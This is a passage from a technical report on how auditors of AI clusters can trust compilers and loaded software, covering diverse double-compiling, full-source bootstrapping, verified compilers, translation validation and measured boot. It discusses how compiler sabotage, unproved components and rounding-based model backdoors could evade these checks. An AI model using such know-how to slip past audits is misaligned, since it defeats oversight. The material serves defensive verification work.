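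Wheeler replies that diverse double-compiling looks for a different kind of failure. Programmers can easily misunderstand the same difficult part of a specification, but they are very unlikely to write matching self-copying backdoors by mistake. Knight and Leveson's programs also had to handle a wide range of inputs, while Wheeler's test involves only one pair that matters, *sP* and *sA*. He concedes that two compilers might mistranslate that pair in the same way, and that this is somewhat more likely than it would be if their errors were independent. He thinks such errors are rare in mature compilers, which have usually passed large test suites and compiled themselves many times.

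This is convincing about accidents but less so about sabotage. On sabotage, Wheeler argues that a trusted compiler is by definition one the auditor has good reason to think is clean, but the auditor still has to find that reason. One intelligence agency might have altered both compilers, or somebody might have used an early version of one to build the other.

Suppose *q* is the chance that the compiler under test has a hidden addition, and *r* is the chance that, if it does, the second compiler has a matching one. The chance that an altered compiler passes is then

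*q* × *r*

If *q* is one in a thousand, and whoever altered one compiler had a one-in-ten chance of altering the other, the chance that both are altered is one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times higher than if the alterations were independent, but ten times lower than the risk with only one compiler.

Wheeler proposes several ways to reduce *r*. The auditor can choose a compiler with no shared code or ancestry, run it on a different processor and operating system, or rearrange the source before compiling it so that it won't trigger a hidden addition. The auditor can also repeat the test with more compilers, or keep one of them secret. The auditor has the advantage of choosing the compilers after the attacker has finished.

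An old compiler may also help, since its makers are unlikely to have planned an attack on a compiler that didn't exist yet, but its age doesn't guarantee that it is safe. A participant in the OCaml discussion argued that an altered compiler could look for common machine instructions in a program's output rather than for a particular compiler's source, and only a few instruction sets are widely used. The participant admitted that such an attack would occasionally damage an unrelated file, such as an image, which would make it easier to notice.

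Writing another compiler used to be expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how language models have made extra versions of programs much cheaper, so people have started experimenting with many implementations of the same specification. An auditor could have language models write several simple second compilers. But if one model wrote them all, they might well share its mistakes, and the auditor would have to consider whether somebody had tampered with the model.

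### Testing the compilers in an AI cluster

In a cluster, diverse double-compiling is best used on the ordinary C++ compiler, because that compiler builds so much of the other software. PyTorch, XLA and much of Triton are C++ programs that GCC or Clang can compile. GCC and Clang have separate code bases, and each can build the other. An auditor who has tested either compiler this way can use it to rebuild PyTorch, XLA and the C++ parts of Triton from source.

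The GPU compilers were themselves built by an ordinary compiler. In Wheeler's notation, AMD's open GPU compiler is *cA* and its parent, the C++ compiler that built it, is *cP*. The auditor has the source code of both, *sA* and *sP*, so outsiders can carry out the whole test. Triton's automatic tuning doesn't interfere with the test, because only the parent compiler has to be deterministic.

Outsiders can't test NVIDIA's final compiler, ptxas, because its source is closed. Testing the open compilers that produce PTX code for ptxas doesn't help, since ptxas could still change the program afterwards. The same is true of libtpu, Google's closed TPU library.

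NVIDIA could let somebody else do the test. Wheeler suggests that government agencies or other widely trusted organisations could examine a company's source in confidence, run the two compilations and publish the hashes. This looks feasible in a domestic audit, where the vendor cooperates. NVIDIA would have to keep exact records of how it built each release. The organisation would also have to review the source of ptxas, a large optimising compiler, because the test would show only that the binary matches the source.

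### Whose compiler rival states would use

The United States and China could each bring their own second compiler, without having to agree on one, and keep it secret until the test or even afterwards. The stage1 binaries would differ, but both stage2 binaries should match *cA*. Each government would then rely on a compiler it had chosen, run on its own machine.

A dishonest compiler on one side couldn't create a false match on the other, but it could create a mismatch, which a government might use to accuse its rival or delay an approval. The two sides would then have to find the cause, which took Wheeler a long time even without an opponent. An agreement could require whichever side reports a mismatch to hand over its compiler so that the other can repeat the test. The reporting government would then lose the advantage of secrecy and need another compiler for next time.

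Finding enough independent compilers could be difficult. GCC and Clang are now large C++ programs, and few compilers can compile them. Wheeler used an Intel compiler, but Intel has since replaced it with one based on LLVM, as Clang is, so it would no longer be an independent check on Clang. Huawei's BiSheng compiler is also based on LLVM. A government that wants an independent check may have to write a simple compiler itself, which can be slow but must support every C++ feature that the tested compiler's source uses.

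Neither government could use its own compiler to check ptxas without NVIDIA's source code, which NVIDIA and the US government would have strong reasons not to show to Chinese auditors.

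## Building the compiler from a small, readable starting program

Diverse double-compiling needs a second compiler that the auditor has grounds to trust, but that compiler was itself built with an earlier compiler binary. In bootstrapping, the auditor starts with a program small enough to read byte by byte, uses it to build a slightly more capable one, and repeats the process until the result is a modern compiler.

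### Why compilers need their own binaries

Programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles. GCC's developers wrote it in C, and since version 4.8, released in 2013, building it has required a C++ compiler. Someone who has GCC's source but no compiler can't build it. In practice they download a compiler binary, which was built with an older binary, and so on back through decades of releases.

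*Debootstrapping without Archeology* (2022) gives two meanings of "bootstrap". Compiler developers use the word for building a compiler with an existing binary of itself. People who build operating systems use it for building a toolchain from a set of starting binaries, called bootstrap seeds. The second meaning matters more to an auditor, because everything built later depends on the seeds.

Most Linux distributions take their seeds for granted. Guix's seeds, which included a shell, GCC, a C library and other basic tools, used to total about 250 MB. The GNU Guix manual calls auditing that much binary code "next to impossible". In 2019 the developers halved the total by replacing GCC, the C library and the linker with much smaller programs, according to GNU Guix's *Guix Reduces Bootstrap Seed by 50%*. GNU Guix's *Guix Further Reduces Bootstrap Seed to 25%* reported that a second reduction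 in 2020 cut it to about 60 MiB.

In 2023 the GNU Guix project reached what it calls a full-source bootstrap. *The Full-Source Bootstrap* describes more than 22,000 packages that all trace back to one 357-byte program.

### From 357 bytes to GCC

That program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and A to F), turns each pair into one byte, and ignores comments. For example, one line of its source contains the pair 58 and the comment POP_EAX. An x86 processor treats the resulting byte as an instruction to take a number from the top of a stack in memory.

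A person can check the whole binary against its source by hand, because each of the 357 bytes corresponds to two hexadecimal digits in the source. With an instruction manual, they can also work out what the bytes do. The developers therefore count the binary as source, according to the GNU Guix manual. As a further check, hex0 can build itself from its source, and the result should match the seed.

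Each later program adds a little to what the next one can use:

| Stage | Language of its source | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | Hexadecimal digits | Turns digits into bytes |
| hex1 | hex0 | One-letter labels for places in the code, so that nobody has to calculate every jump by hand |
| hex2 | hex1 | Labels of any length |
| M0 | hex2 | Names for machine instructions, which makes it a simple assembler |
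| cc_x86 | M0 | Compiles a small part of the C language |
| M2-Planet | That small part of C | Compiles more of C, for several kinds of processor |
| GNU Mes | C and Scheme | Runs programs in the language Scheme, including a C compiler called MesCC |
| tcc | C | Compiles most of standard C |
| GCC 4.0.4 | C | Optimises code and compiles larger programs |
| GCC 4.7.4 | C | Compiles C++ |
| GCC 10.4, then 13.1 | C++ | Compile the C++ that current software uses |

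Mes is an interpreter that runs Scheme programs directly from their text, so its C compiler, MesCC, which is written in Scheme, needs no compiling before use. The interpreter is about 5,000 lines of simple C. MesCC produces slow code, but it only has to compile an adapted version of tcc, to which Guix's developers apply 31 patches.

After tcc, the developers mostly rely on old software. Each GCC has to be old enough for the previous compiler to build and new enough to build the next one. The last few rows of the table follow the live-bootstrap project. Guix's 2023 route used GCC 2.95.3, from 2001, although a developer in GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2025) reported that newer work skips that version.

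*live-bootstrap* (Štikonas, Dersey and fosslinux, 2021) is a project to build a complete, usable Linux system from source that people can audit. Its definition of source is stricter than Guix's. Besides binaries, it excludes configuration scripts and other program-generated files, even if they look like ordinary text. By December 2025 the project's instructions had 181 steps, according to a commenter on Hacker News.

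### Replacing the kernel

A compiler needs another program, normally the Linux kernel, to load it, give it files and save its output. If the kernel altered a file before hex0 read it, the auditor's reading of the seed would be wasted. *stage0-posix*, the project that supplies the stages from hex0 to M2-Planet, lists the kernel as the one part that the seed cannot produce.

live-bootstrap fills this gap with builder-hex0, a tiny kernel whose source also consists of commented hexadecimal digits. It runs the early compilers, Mes and tcc. tcc then builds Fiwix, a much simpler kernel modelled on Linux 2.0, and Fiwix runs the build until GCC can compile Linux itself.

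The method still has practical limits. In March 2026 a developer wrote in GNU Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) that the display is the only hardware programs can use before Linux starts, so everything else has to happen in memory. In June another developer pointed out there that the process still runs on top of UEFI, the firmware that starts modern PCs. The same developer noted that the two kernels a plain C toolchain can currently build, Fiwix and an adapted Linux 2.4, work only on 32-bit x86.

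### Other processors

Guix's full-source bootstrap also works only on x86, and its 64-bit version starts with the same 32-bit program. The seed is not the obstacle, since a GNU Guix patch lists hex0 seeds of 431 bytes for 64-bit x86 and 526 bytes for AArch64, Arm's 64-bit architecture.

The later steps are harder because old compilers predate newer processors. GCC first officially supported AArch64 in version 4.8, which was also the first version to need a C++ compiler. Linaro, an engineering group that works on Arm software, had added AArch64 support to version 4.7, which doesn't need one. In June 2026 a developer in the GNU Guix logs described using Linaro's version for a 64-bit route that still had a few shortcuts. According to the same logs, another developer posted a full AArch64 route as a draft change to Nixpkgs.

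Developers working on RISC-V, an open processor design, had to add support to an old GCC themselves. Zarraga (2024), in *Bootstrapping path discovered for RISC-V 64bit*, announced a bootstrapping path up to GCC 9. Moving it into Guix was harder, and a developer on the GNU Guix mailing list later reported getting stuck at GCC 7.

This affects AI clusters because NVIDIA's GB200 servers use AArch64 processors to run the operating system. As a workaround, an auditor could finish the bootstrap on an x86 PC and compile the AArch64 software there, since GCC can produce code for a different processor from the one it runs on.

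### What the auditor still has to trust

The processor executes every stage, so the auditor has to trust it and the firmware that starts the machine. That firmware is typically tens of thousands of times larger than the seed. The stage0 developers hope to run the first stages on Knight, a processor simple enough to build from individual logic chips, but nobody can use it for this yet. The auditor can choose the machine, though, and could repeat the bootstrap on several machines from different makers and compare the results.

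Someone also has to use another computer to put the seed and the source files on a disk. Štikonas and colleagues call this an unsolved problem. A compromised computer could change the files while copying them. Preparing the disk on two unrelated computers and comparing the copies would make that much harder.

The 357-byte figure leaves out the 25 MiB binary of Guile, a Scheme system, that Guix uses to direct its first builds. If we include it, Guix has reduced its starting binaries by a factor of about ten rather than about 700,000. The Guix developers said in 2023 that they wanted to remove this binary but hadn't yet worked out how. live-bootstrap doesn't start from Guile, so it is the better choice for an auditor who wants the smallest set of unread binaries.

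The source code takes more work to review than the binaries. At the 200 lines an hour assumed earlier for reviewing updates, one person could read the Mes interpreter in 25 hours, though that is probably optimistic for such unusual code. In *Reviewing live-bootstrap*, Faase (2025) described spending two years studying stage0, the earliest part of the process, to find out which sources it depends on and help others review them. His *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap* traces every process and source file on x86 up to the first tcc.

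Nobody will read the several versions of GCC in full, since each has millions of lines, but an auditor can reasonably examine them less closely than the early stages. Many people have kept copies of GCC 4.7 for over a decade, so the auditor can check that its source hasn't changed since, and anyone who hid malicious code in it would have had to plan very far ahead. The patches and the purpose-built programs such as Mes are newer and have had far fewer readers, so they deserve most of the reviewers' time.

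Few people maintain these programs. *GNU Mes 0.27.1 released* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2025) reports that the version contained 53 changes, made by four people over a year. An auditor could read all of them. But the XZ case showed how a helpful newcomer can gain control of a small project, and live-bootstrap has used XZ. One version of its instructions builds XZ 5.4.1, which isn't one of the two releases with the backdoor but came out in January 2023, when Jia Tan was already contributing.

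### Combining a bootstrap with a second compiler

If a suitable second compiler exists, Wheeler's diverse double-compiling test takes less work than a bootstrap. It needs two main compilations, plus any work needed to explain a mismatch. Most of the work in a bootstrap is reading the source. A bootstrap also takes well over a hundred builds, but its developers have automated them and the machine time is modest. *obuild*, a stripped-down version for personal research, gets from a 640-byte seed to GCC 4.0.4 in about 30 minutes on one PC.

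A full-source bootstrap covers tools that Wheeler's GCC test left out. NixOS, a Linux distribution, is built from a seed of roughly twenty prebuilt programs. In *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed that altering one of these programs, a build tool that is not a compiler, could affect almost every program in a complete installer. Neither a second compiler nor a reproducible rebuild would reveal the change if both builds used the same altered tool. A full-source bootstrap builds such tools from source too, so an attacker has far fewer binaries in which to hide anything.

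The auditor can also use the bootstrapped GCC as the second compiler in Wheeler's test. Its traceable origins make it less likely to contain an addition that matches one in the compiler under test.

Diverse double-compiling can in turn expose a fault in the bootstrap. Suppose the firmware on the auditor's PC had inserted code into the new GCC, which then inserted the same code into the programs it compiled. The final comparison with the operator's compiler would fail unless that compiler also contained the inserted code.

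Bootstrapping also suits two governments that don't trust each other. Each could run the same steps on its own machines, and then they could compare hashes of the results. They wouldn't first have to find a compiler whose origins both accept. They could use x86 processors from different companies, such as Intel and Shanghai-based Zhaoxin. If they got the same GCC, any hidden addition would have to be in the source they shared or in both sets of hardware.

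### How far a bootstrap reaches into AI software

It is feasible to build the ordinary compilers used for AI software from a small, readable starting program. Guix 1.5, released in January 2026, includes GCC 15.2 and LLVM 21.1, according to Linuxiac's *GNU Guix 1.5 Brings Plasma 6.5, GNOME 46, Rootless Mode, and More*. The release also added fully bootstrapped compilers for Zig and the Mono version of C#.

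live-bootstrap gets as far as Python, which most AI programs need. Python's interpreter is mainly C, but Python scripts generate some of its source files, so building it from scratch raises the same problem as building a compiler. The developers start with Python 2.0.1, rewrite a few of its scripts in C, and go through eight versions to reach 3.11.1.

The Rust compiler and container images can also be built this way. In January 2025 a StageX developer described the project in the GNU Guix logs as a set of container images built from stage0 "all the way up to rustc and beyond". The builds are deterministic, and several people sign the results. An auditor could use StageX to build the Nova driver, which is written in Rust, or use its images as the base of a container for an inference server.

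PyTorch and XLA are written mostly in C++ and Python, so bootstrapped versions of GCC and Python could in principle build them. But a single prebuilt library or code generator among their hundreds of dependencies would become another seed, probably one that nobody can read. Guix's main collection restricts prebuilt components, but much specialised research software goes into a separate collection, Guix-Science, first released in September 2026. *Announcing the first Guix-Science release!* (Garbage, Tournier and Pastor Pérez, 2026) explains that Guix-Science has a more permissive policy on such components. So an auditor can't assume that a package traces back to the 357-byte seed just because Guix can install it.

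On AMD hardware, the chain could extend to the GPU's instructions. An auditor could build AMD's open compiler with a bootstrapped C++ compiler and then use it to compile the approved GPU kernels. The auditor would still have to find and replace any prebuilt parts in AMD's build process. AMD's closed GPU firmware would stay outside the chain. Guix's standard system uses a version of Linux that leaves out closed firmware, so it could run the auditor's build machine but not the cluster.

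On NVIDIA hardware, the chain stops one step earlier, because a bootstrapped LLVM can produce PTX but the closed-source ptxas has to translate it into machine code. For an auditor, ptxas is effectively a second seed, about 100,000 times the size of the first. The ready-made kernels in cuBLAS and cuDNN are also closed seeds, as is Google's libtpu on TPUs. If NVIDIA let a trusted organisation examine the source of ptxas in confidence, that organisation could also build it with a bootstrapped C++ compiler.

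## Proving that compiled code does what its source says

A full-source bootstrap gives the auditor a compiler with a known history, but GCC's millions of lines of source could still contain a bug or a hidden addition. A verified compiler comes with a mathematical proof that its output does what the source specifies. A program called a proof assistant checks every step, so nobody has to check the whole proof by hand. Other tools check a single compiled program, whichever compiler produced it. Both methods are applied before the code runs, unlike zero-knowledge proofs of computation, which show that one particular run was correct.

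### The theorem

Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), states the guarantee for CompCert, a C compiler from the French research institute INRIA. Suppose the compiler turns a source program *S* into a compiled program *C*. Then

*S* safe ⟹ (∀*B*, *C* ⇓ *B* ⟹ *S* ⇓ *B*)

Here *C* ⇓ *B* means that the compiled program *C* can run with behaviour *B*. A behaviour consists of the program's inputs and outputs, in order, and whether it finishes, runs for ever or crashes. The source program *S* is safe if it can never perform an undefined operation, such as reading past the end of an array. In words, if the source program is safe, the compiled program can do only what the source allows.

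For example, suppose a C program adds the results of two functions, one of which prints "a" and the other "b". The C standard doesn't specify which function runs first, so the source allows both "ab" and "ba". A compiled program that always prints "ab" satisfies the theorem, but one that prints "ab" and then opens a network connection does not.

CompCert's 2009 version translated a program in 14 passes. For each pass, the proof shows that every step of the program before the pass corresponds to one or more steps afterwards, with the same inputs and outputs. Each pass, and therefore the whole sequence, preserves the program's behaviour. The compiler may also refuse to compile a program. Leroy points out that even a useless compiler that always reports an error would count as verified.

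The theorem guarantees nothing if the source isn't safe, and C programs often contain undefined operations that their programmers missed. An auditor therefore needs separate evidence that the source is safe.

The theorem also covers only behaviour that is observable from outside the program, so it doesn't limit how much time, memory or electricity the compiled program uses. This matters less for GPU use, because a serving program has to call the driver to start work on a GPU. If the formal description of the program counts those calls as outputs, the compiler can't add any.

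### CompCert and the tools around it

In 2009, CompCert compiled a large subset of C for PowerPC processors, which are popular in aircraft. The definitions and proofs were 42,000 lines long and took about three person-years. On a small set of tests, the compiled programs ran on average 12% slower than those GCC produced at its second optimisation level.

CompCert now handles almost all of the 2011 version of C, and also produces code for ARM, RISC-V and x86. In March 2026 the company AbsInt, with guidance from Airbus, qualified the compiler for a flight computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. For the first time, the maker of critical avionics software could count its choice of compiler towards certification. This is a useful precedent for an AI auditor because a regulator has accepted a proof about a compiler as evidence about the programs it compiles.

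Leroy lists what users still have to trust. The formal definitions of C and of the processor's instructions could be wrong. The parser, which reads the source text, was unverified in 2009, as were the assembler and linker. The proof assistant, Coq (now called Rocq), might have a bug. The developers have since verified the parser and the type checker, but in 2023 they were still fixing minor errors in an unverified part of the front end.

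Leroy's remaining item matters most for Thompson's attack. His team wrote the verified parts of CompCert in Coq's own language. To make a runnable compiler, they use Coq to translate those parts into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and then compile the result with the OCaml compiler. The proof covers only the Coq text, so an altered OCaml compiler could add code to the CompCert binary that appears nowhere in that text, and the proof would still be valid.

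The proof alone doesn't remove this risk, but an auditor could reduce it with methods already described, such as building OCaml from source with Camlboot.

### A compiler that compiles itself inside the proof assistant

CakeML is a programming language based on Standard ML and a verified compiler for that language. In *CakeML* (2014), Kumar, Myreen and colleagues describe what they believe was the first verified compiler to compile itself. The current compiler produces machine code for six processor architectures, according to the CakeML project, and its proof covers everything from reading the source text to writing the final bytes.

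Tan, Myreen and colleagues (2019), in *The verified CakeML compiler backend*, explain how they obtain the compiler's own binary. They define the compiler as a mathematical function inside HOL4, a proof assistant. A tool then converts that function into a CakeML program and proves that the program computes the same thing. Next, HOL4 applies the compiler function to the program, one logical inference at a time. The result is a theorem of the form

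compile(compiler program) = these bytes

Combining this with the proof that the compiler is correct gives a theorem that running the bytes produces the same output as the compiler function. The conversion took about 9 hours and the evaluation another 24 to 30.

CakeML addresses Thompson's problem much more directly than CompCert does, because no existing compiler binary translates the CakeML compiler. Myreen (2021), in *The CakeML Project's Quest for Ever Stronger Correctness Theorems*, explains that the same method works for other programs. The final theorem describes the machine code without reference to the compiler.

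But HOL4 is also a program, and an ordinary ML compiler built it. An altered HOL4 could accept a false theorem or print the wrong bytes. An auditor could repeat the calculation with a copy of HOL4 built by a different ML compiler and compare the bytes, much as in diverse double-compiling. Tan and colleagues also use a short piece of unverified assembly code to set up memory before the program starts, and they haven't proved anything about linking.

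CakeML's type system removes one of the limits on CompCert's theorem. A CakeML program that passes the type checker can't perform an undefined operation, so the auditor doesn't need separate evidence of this. The program can still run out of memory, but Myreen describes a later method for proving how much memory a particular program needs.

Other work reduces what users have to trust below the compiler. Kanabar (2023) proved a version of the theorem against an official specification of Arm's 64-bit instructions. Earlier versions had relied on the researchers' own description of those instructions. The CakeML developers also designed a small processor, Silver, and proved that its circuit description carries out its instructions correctly. Silver is impractical for running large AI models, but an auditor might use something like it in a monitoring device.

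Neither CompCert nor CakeML can replace the compilers in an AI cluster. CompCert doesn't compile C++, the main language of PyTorch, XLA and Triton, and CakeML compiles the programming language ML, which operators don't use for serving programs. The two compilers are better suited to building the auditor's own tools. Myreen lists verified network filters, file-comparison tools and proof checkers built with CakeML, and says developers are using it for monitors and attestation software that run on the seL4 kernel.

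### Mistakes and sabotage

The best evidence that these proofs matter in practice is a study published in 2011, in which researchers spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and investigated any differences in output. They reported 325 previously unknown defects in 11 compilers, as Sewell, Myreen and Klein note in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013). The Csmith researchers found cases where GCC and LLVM generated incorrect code even with optimisation turned off.

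Researchers found a handful of bugs in CompCert, all outside its proved passes. In one, the unverified front end mishandled a comparison with −1, so a function returned 0 instead of 1. After about six processor-years of testing, they had found no case where the early 2011 development version produced wrong code, though they had found such cases in every other compiler they tested.

CompCert's proof also depends on an accurate formal description of the processor. The compiler sometimes produced a PowerPC instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof was sound, but the description left out the field's size limit. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no faulty program resulted.

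In the study, the researchers never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result for a Csmith program. This supports Wheeler's view that matching accidental errors are rare, although it can't show whether somebody has sabotaged both compilers.

Random testing is generally poor at detecting sabotage. Thompson's compiler behaved normally except when it compiled the login program or itself, and Csmith would almost certainly never generate either. A compiler could pass millions of random tests and still contain this kind of sabotage.

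A proof covers both mistakes and sabotage, because the theorem applies to every source program, including any that an attacker targets. If someone added code to a proved pass that changed what a safe program does, the theorem would be false and the proof assistant would reject the proof. An attacker would therefore concentrate on the unproved parts, which in CompCert include the assembler, the linker and the OCaml compiler. In CakeML the main targets would be HOL4 and the software that loads the finished program.

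### Checking one compilation at a time

Operators are unlikely to give up GCC or NVIDIA's compilers, but an auditor can check the output of a compiler without trusting it. In translation validation, a separate program compares one compiled program with its source. Leroy writes the requirement as

Validate(*S*, *C*) = true ⟹ *S* ≈ *C*

where *S* ≈ *C* means that *C* preserves the behaviour of *S*. It doesn't matter whether the compiler is closed, faulty or malicious, provided the checker is correct.

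CompCert uses this method for one of its own passes, register allocation. A processor has only a few registers, which are its fastest storage, and two values that a program needs at the same time can't share one. Checking an assignment of values to registers is much easier than finding a good one, so CompCert lets unverified code find the assignment. A small verified program then checks it, and compilation stops if there is a clash.

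No checker can correctly decide, for every source program and compiled program, whether the two match, so a safe checker rejects any pair it can't confirm. It will reject some honest compilations, and the auditor then has to investigate or ask the operator to simplify the source.

The most thorough example involves the seL4 kernel. The proof of its C source assumed that GCC, an unverified compiler, would compile that source correctly. Sewell and colleagues first tried CompCert but weren't satisfied, because its definition of C might differ from the one in seL4's proof and the two projects used proof assistants with incompatible logics.

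They instead translated both the C source and GCC's machine code into the same simple language, which represents each function as a kind of flow chart. For the machine code, they used a formal description of ARM's instructions that researchers at Cambridge had extensively tested against real processors. Automatic solvers then searched for any case where a C function and its compiled version would give different results. For loops, the tool looked for a point where the states of the two versions corresponded, and proved by induction that they would always correspond there.

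The table shows the results for GCC 4.5.1 at two levels of optimisation.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Machine instructions in the kernel | 11,736 | 12,299 |
| Pairs of functions to compare | 260 | 225 |
| Proved to match | 234 | 145 |
| Proof attempted but failed | 0 | 18 |
| Not attempted or abandoned | 26 | 62 |
| Time for the comparison | 59 minutes | 4 hours 23 minutes |

At level 1, the tool confirmed every function that the original seL4 proof had fully covered. Of the 26 functions it didn't confirm, 21 control hardware directly and had no proof at the source level either. At level 2, which seL4 normally uses, the compiler rearranges loops in ways the tool often couldn't handle. Level 1 makes the kernel 15–20% slower. An AI company would resist a slowdown of that size, because it would have to buy considerably more chips to provide the same level of service.

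Sewell and colleagues found no errors in GCC, but they found several places where GCC and the seL4 proof interpreted C differently. They also changed some data types and two functions in the kernel so that the checker could handle them. An auditor should expect to negotiate similar changes with an operator.

The checker is also a program that someone has to trust. To address this, *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) describes work on repeating the seL4 result in Isabelle/HOL, which is more dependable than the solvers but slower.

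Researchers have since applied the method to newer processors. Heiser (2021), in *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, announced the first such result for a 64-bit architecture. The Trustworthy Systems team's own summary, *Proving compilation correctness*, says that seL4 now follows its specification even when built with an untrusted compiler. Heiser (2026) therefore no longer counts the compiler as part of seL4's trusted computing base.

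Even so, seL4's *Verified Configurations* lists parts of the kernel that the proofs don't cover, including startup and address translation for devices. The second exception is serious for an AI cluster, because address translation is the main way to confine GPUs and network cards to their own part of the server's memory.

### LLVM and NVIDIA's closed compiler

Alive2, released in 2021, applies translation validation to LLVM. It compares the intermediate code before and after an optimisation and uses a solver to search for an input on which the two versions behave differently. Its developers ran it on LLVM's own test suite and reported 47 new bugs.

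Alive2 checks only a limited number of iterations of each loop, so it can miss an error that appears in a later one. It also doesn't check the last stage of compilation, from LLVM's intermediate code to machine instructions. AMD's GPU compiler and Triton both use LLVM, so an auditor could apply Alive2 to some of their work, though somebody would probably have to add support for operations that exist only on GPUs.

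Translation validation could help most with ptxas, NVIDIA's closed final compiler. Diverse double-compiling and bootstrapping both require its source code, but translation validation would require only its input and output and exact descriptions of PTX and the chip's instructions. NVIDIA could disclose the instruction set, as AMD already does for its data-centre GPUs, and still keep the compiler secret. A Chinese auditor might have a realistic chance of getting the instruction set, but almost certainly couldn't get the source code of ptxas.

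The checking would also need to be fast. Sewell and colleagues' tool handled about 200 instructions a minute on one processor core. At that rate, checking 1,000 GPU kernels of 2,000 instructions each would take about a week. That would be acceptable for kernels the operator compiles in advance, but far too slow for kernels the cluster generates while users wait. The estimate is rough because a few difficult loops can take longer to check than all the other code.

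### Tensor graphs and GPU kernels

Researchers have applied formal methods to several parts of the software for AI chips, but nobody has published a chain of proofs from a model's source code to the instructions an NVIDIA GPU runs.

At the top, graph compilers such as XLA replace groups of operations with faster equivalents. For example, exchanging the rows and columns of a matrix twice leaves it unchanged, so the compiler can delete both steps. A rule like this should hold for arrays of any size and any number of dimensions, so a tool can't check every case individually. TensorRight, a 2025 system, calculates a number of dimensions beyond which no new kind of error can appear, then uses a solver to check the cases up to that number. It proved 115 of 175 rules taken from one part of XLA.

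TensorRight restates those rules in its own language and proves them sound, but it doesn't prove that XLA's C++ code applies them correctly. An auditor would still need to validate XLA's output or trust that code.

In 2019, NVIDIA researchers published a formal version of the memory model for PTX, a lower-level language. A memory model specifies what one thread may read after another writes to memory. The researchers also proved that a translation of C++'s synchronisation operations into PTX preserves the operations' meaning. The formal model gives a checker a precise account of one of the hardest parts of PTX, but not of the whole language.

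Volta, another tool from 2025, checks whether two GPU kernels compute the same function. It handles matrix multiplication and attention, the operation in which a language model weighs earlier words against each other. An auditor could use a tool like this to compare a fast, complicated kernel with a short one that a person can read.

Parallelism makes these proofs harder. Leroy's 2009 proof covered single-threaded programs, and the seL4 proof assumed a single processor with interrupts mostly switched off. A GPU kernel may run thousands of threads at once, and a checker has to consider every order in which they might use shared memory.

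Compilers for AI chips often reorder additions, which changes the rounding, so the fast kernel and the readable one can give slightly different results. Checkers commonly avoid this problem by treating the numbers as exact, so the order of additions makes no difference. But such a checker would approve the backdoored models that Chen, Peng and colleagues built, because the backdoors relied on changes in rounding.

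Ignoring rounding does much less harm when auditors need to determine whether a program trains a model, because code that updates weights differs from code that doesn't by far more than the last digit of its results.

The auditor may not need to prove full equivalence. Leroy describes proof-carrying code, in which a compiler supplies machine code with a proof that the code obeys a stated rule. The rule might be that a GPU kernel writes only to its declared output area and never to the memory that holds the weights. Such a rule doesn't depend on rounding, and proving it should be much simpler than proving equivalence. The serving program, which decides what each area of memory contains, would also need a proof.

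Any proof about the final machine code needs a description of what each instruction does. The seL4 team could draw on Cambridge's work describing ARM's instructions, which began in 2000. NVIDIA's GPUs have no public equivalent, and outsiders who worked out a description for one generation would soon have to start on the next.

### Proofs written by AI

Until recently, the labor required was enough to rule out proofs for most software. The proof for seL4's 9,500 lines of C is more than 200,000 lines long, or about 21 lines for each line of code. At that ratio, a 300,000-line serving program would need more than six million lines of proof. At the CompCert team's pace of about 14,000 lines per person per year, that would take 450 person-years.

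AI systems can now write many such proofs. In a benchmark published in September 2025, researchers gave language models about 12,500 formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proof, but only 27% in Lean, which left more of the steps to them. Models have improved a lot since then.

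Several companies now sell this as a service, including Harmonic, Theorem, Axiom Math and &Truth, according to Latent Space's *The War Against Slop and an Emerging Weapon to Fight it* (2026). Clark Barrett, a co-founder of &Truth, told Latent Space that testing tools find many problems but leave developers "never quite sure, did I find all of them".

An auditor can't infer from success on benchmark tasks how much work it would take to verify a GPU compiler. Few public figures exist for AI-written proofs on projects the size of CompCert or seL4, so the 450 person-years is best read as the effort required before AI, and how much AI reduces it is still unknown.

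The auditor doesn't have to trust whoever wrote a proof, human or machine. Coq, for example, builds a complete record of each proof, and a small, separate part of Coq checks that record. The operator's AI system could therefore write the proofs for the operator's code. Two rival governments could each check the same proof on their own machines, without agreeing on who should write it.

The auditor still has to read the theorem, because an AI system could produce a correct proof of a statement that leaves out something important, as CompCert's description of the PowerPC left out the limit on the size of a number. Someone has to define "does not update the weights" precisely enough for a proof assistant, and both sides have to agree that the definition means what they intended.

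The proof checker also needs to be more reliable when proofs come from a party with a reason to cheat. Leroy thought bugs in Coq were probably the least of his concerns, but a dishonest operator could search for one and write a proof that exploits it. The auditor can recheck proofs with a second, independently written program. Since 2019, CompCert's developers have ensured that coqchk, a separate checker for Coq proofs, can recheck their whole development.

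Reducing the work needed to write proofs will help most with open software, such as the serving program, the operating system and AMD's compiler. It will help less with ptxas, because an AI system can't prove that a sequence of GPU instructions matches its PTX until somebody has established what each instruction does.

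## Confirming what is loaded and running on the machines

A matching rebuild or a proof gives the auditor confidence in one binary, but the operator could load a different one. The auditor therefore also needs evidence from the machines. On current hardware, this evidence comes from a chain of checks that begins when a server powers on.

### From power-on to a signed report

A server loads its software in stages. Code in the processor's read-only memory runs first and loads the firmware. The firmware sets up the memory and other devices, then loads a bootloader, which loads the operating system's kernel. Only then can the serving program start. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains how hardware can check and record these stages. Gloria Z wrote it as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it doesn't necessarily reflect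 the institute's views.

With secure boot, each stage of startup checks the next stage's digital signature and runs that stage only if the signature is valid. Whoever holds a private key can sign a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't make a new one. The vendor normally signs the firmware and builds its own public key into the chip. This stops the operator from loading firmware that the vendor hasn't signed, but it gives an outside auditor no evidence of what the machine loaded.

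Measured boot creates that evidence. Before each stage starts the next, it hashes the next stage's code and adds the result to a special register. Software can't write a value of its choice into this register. It can only update the register by a fixed rule:

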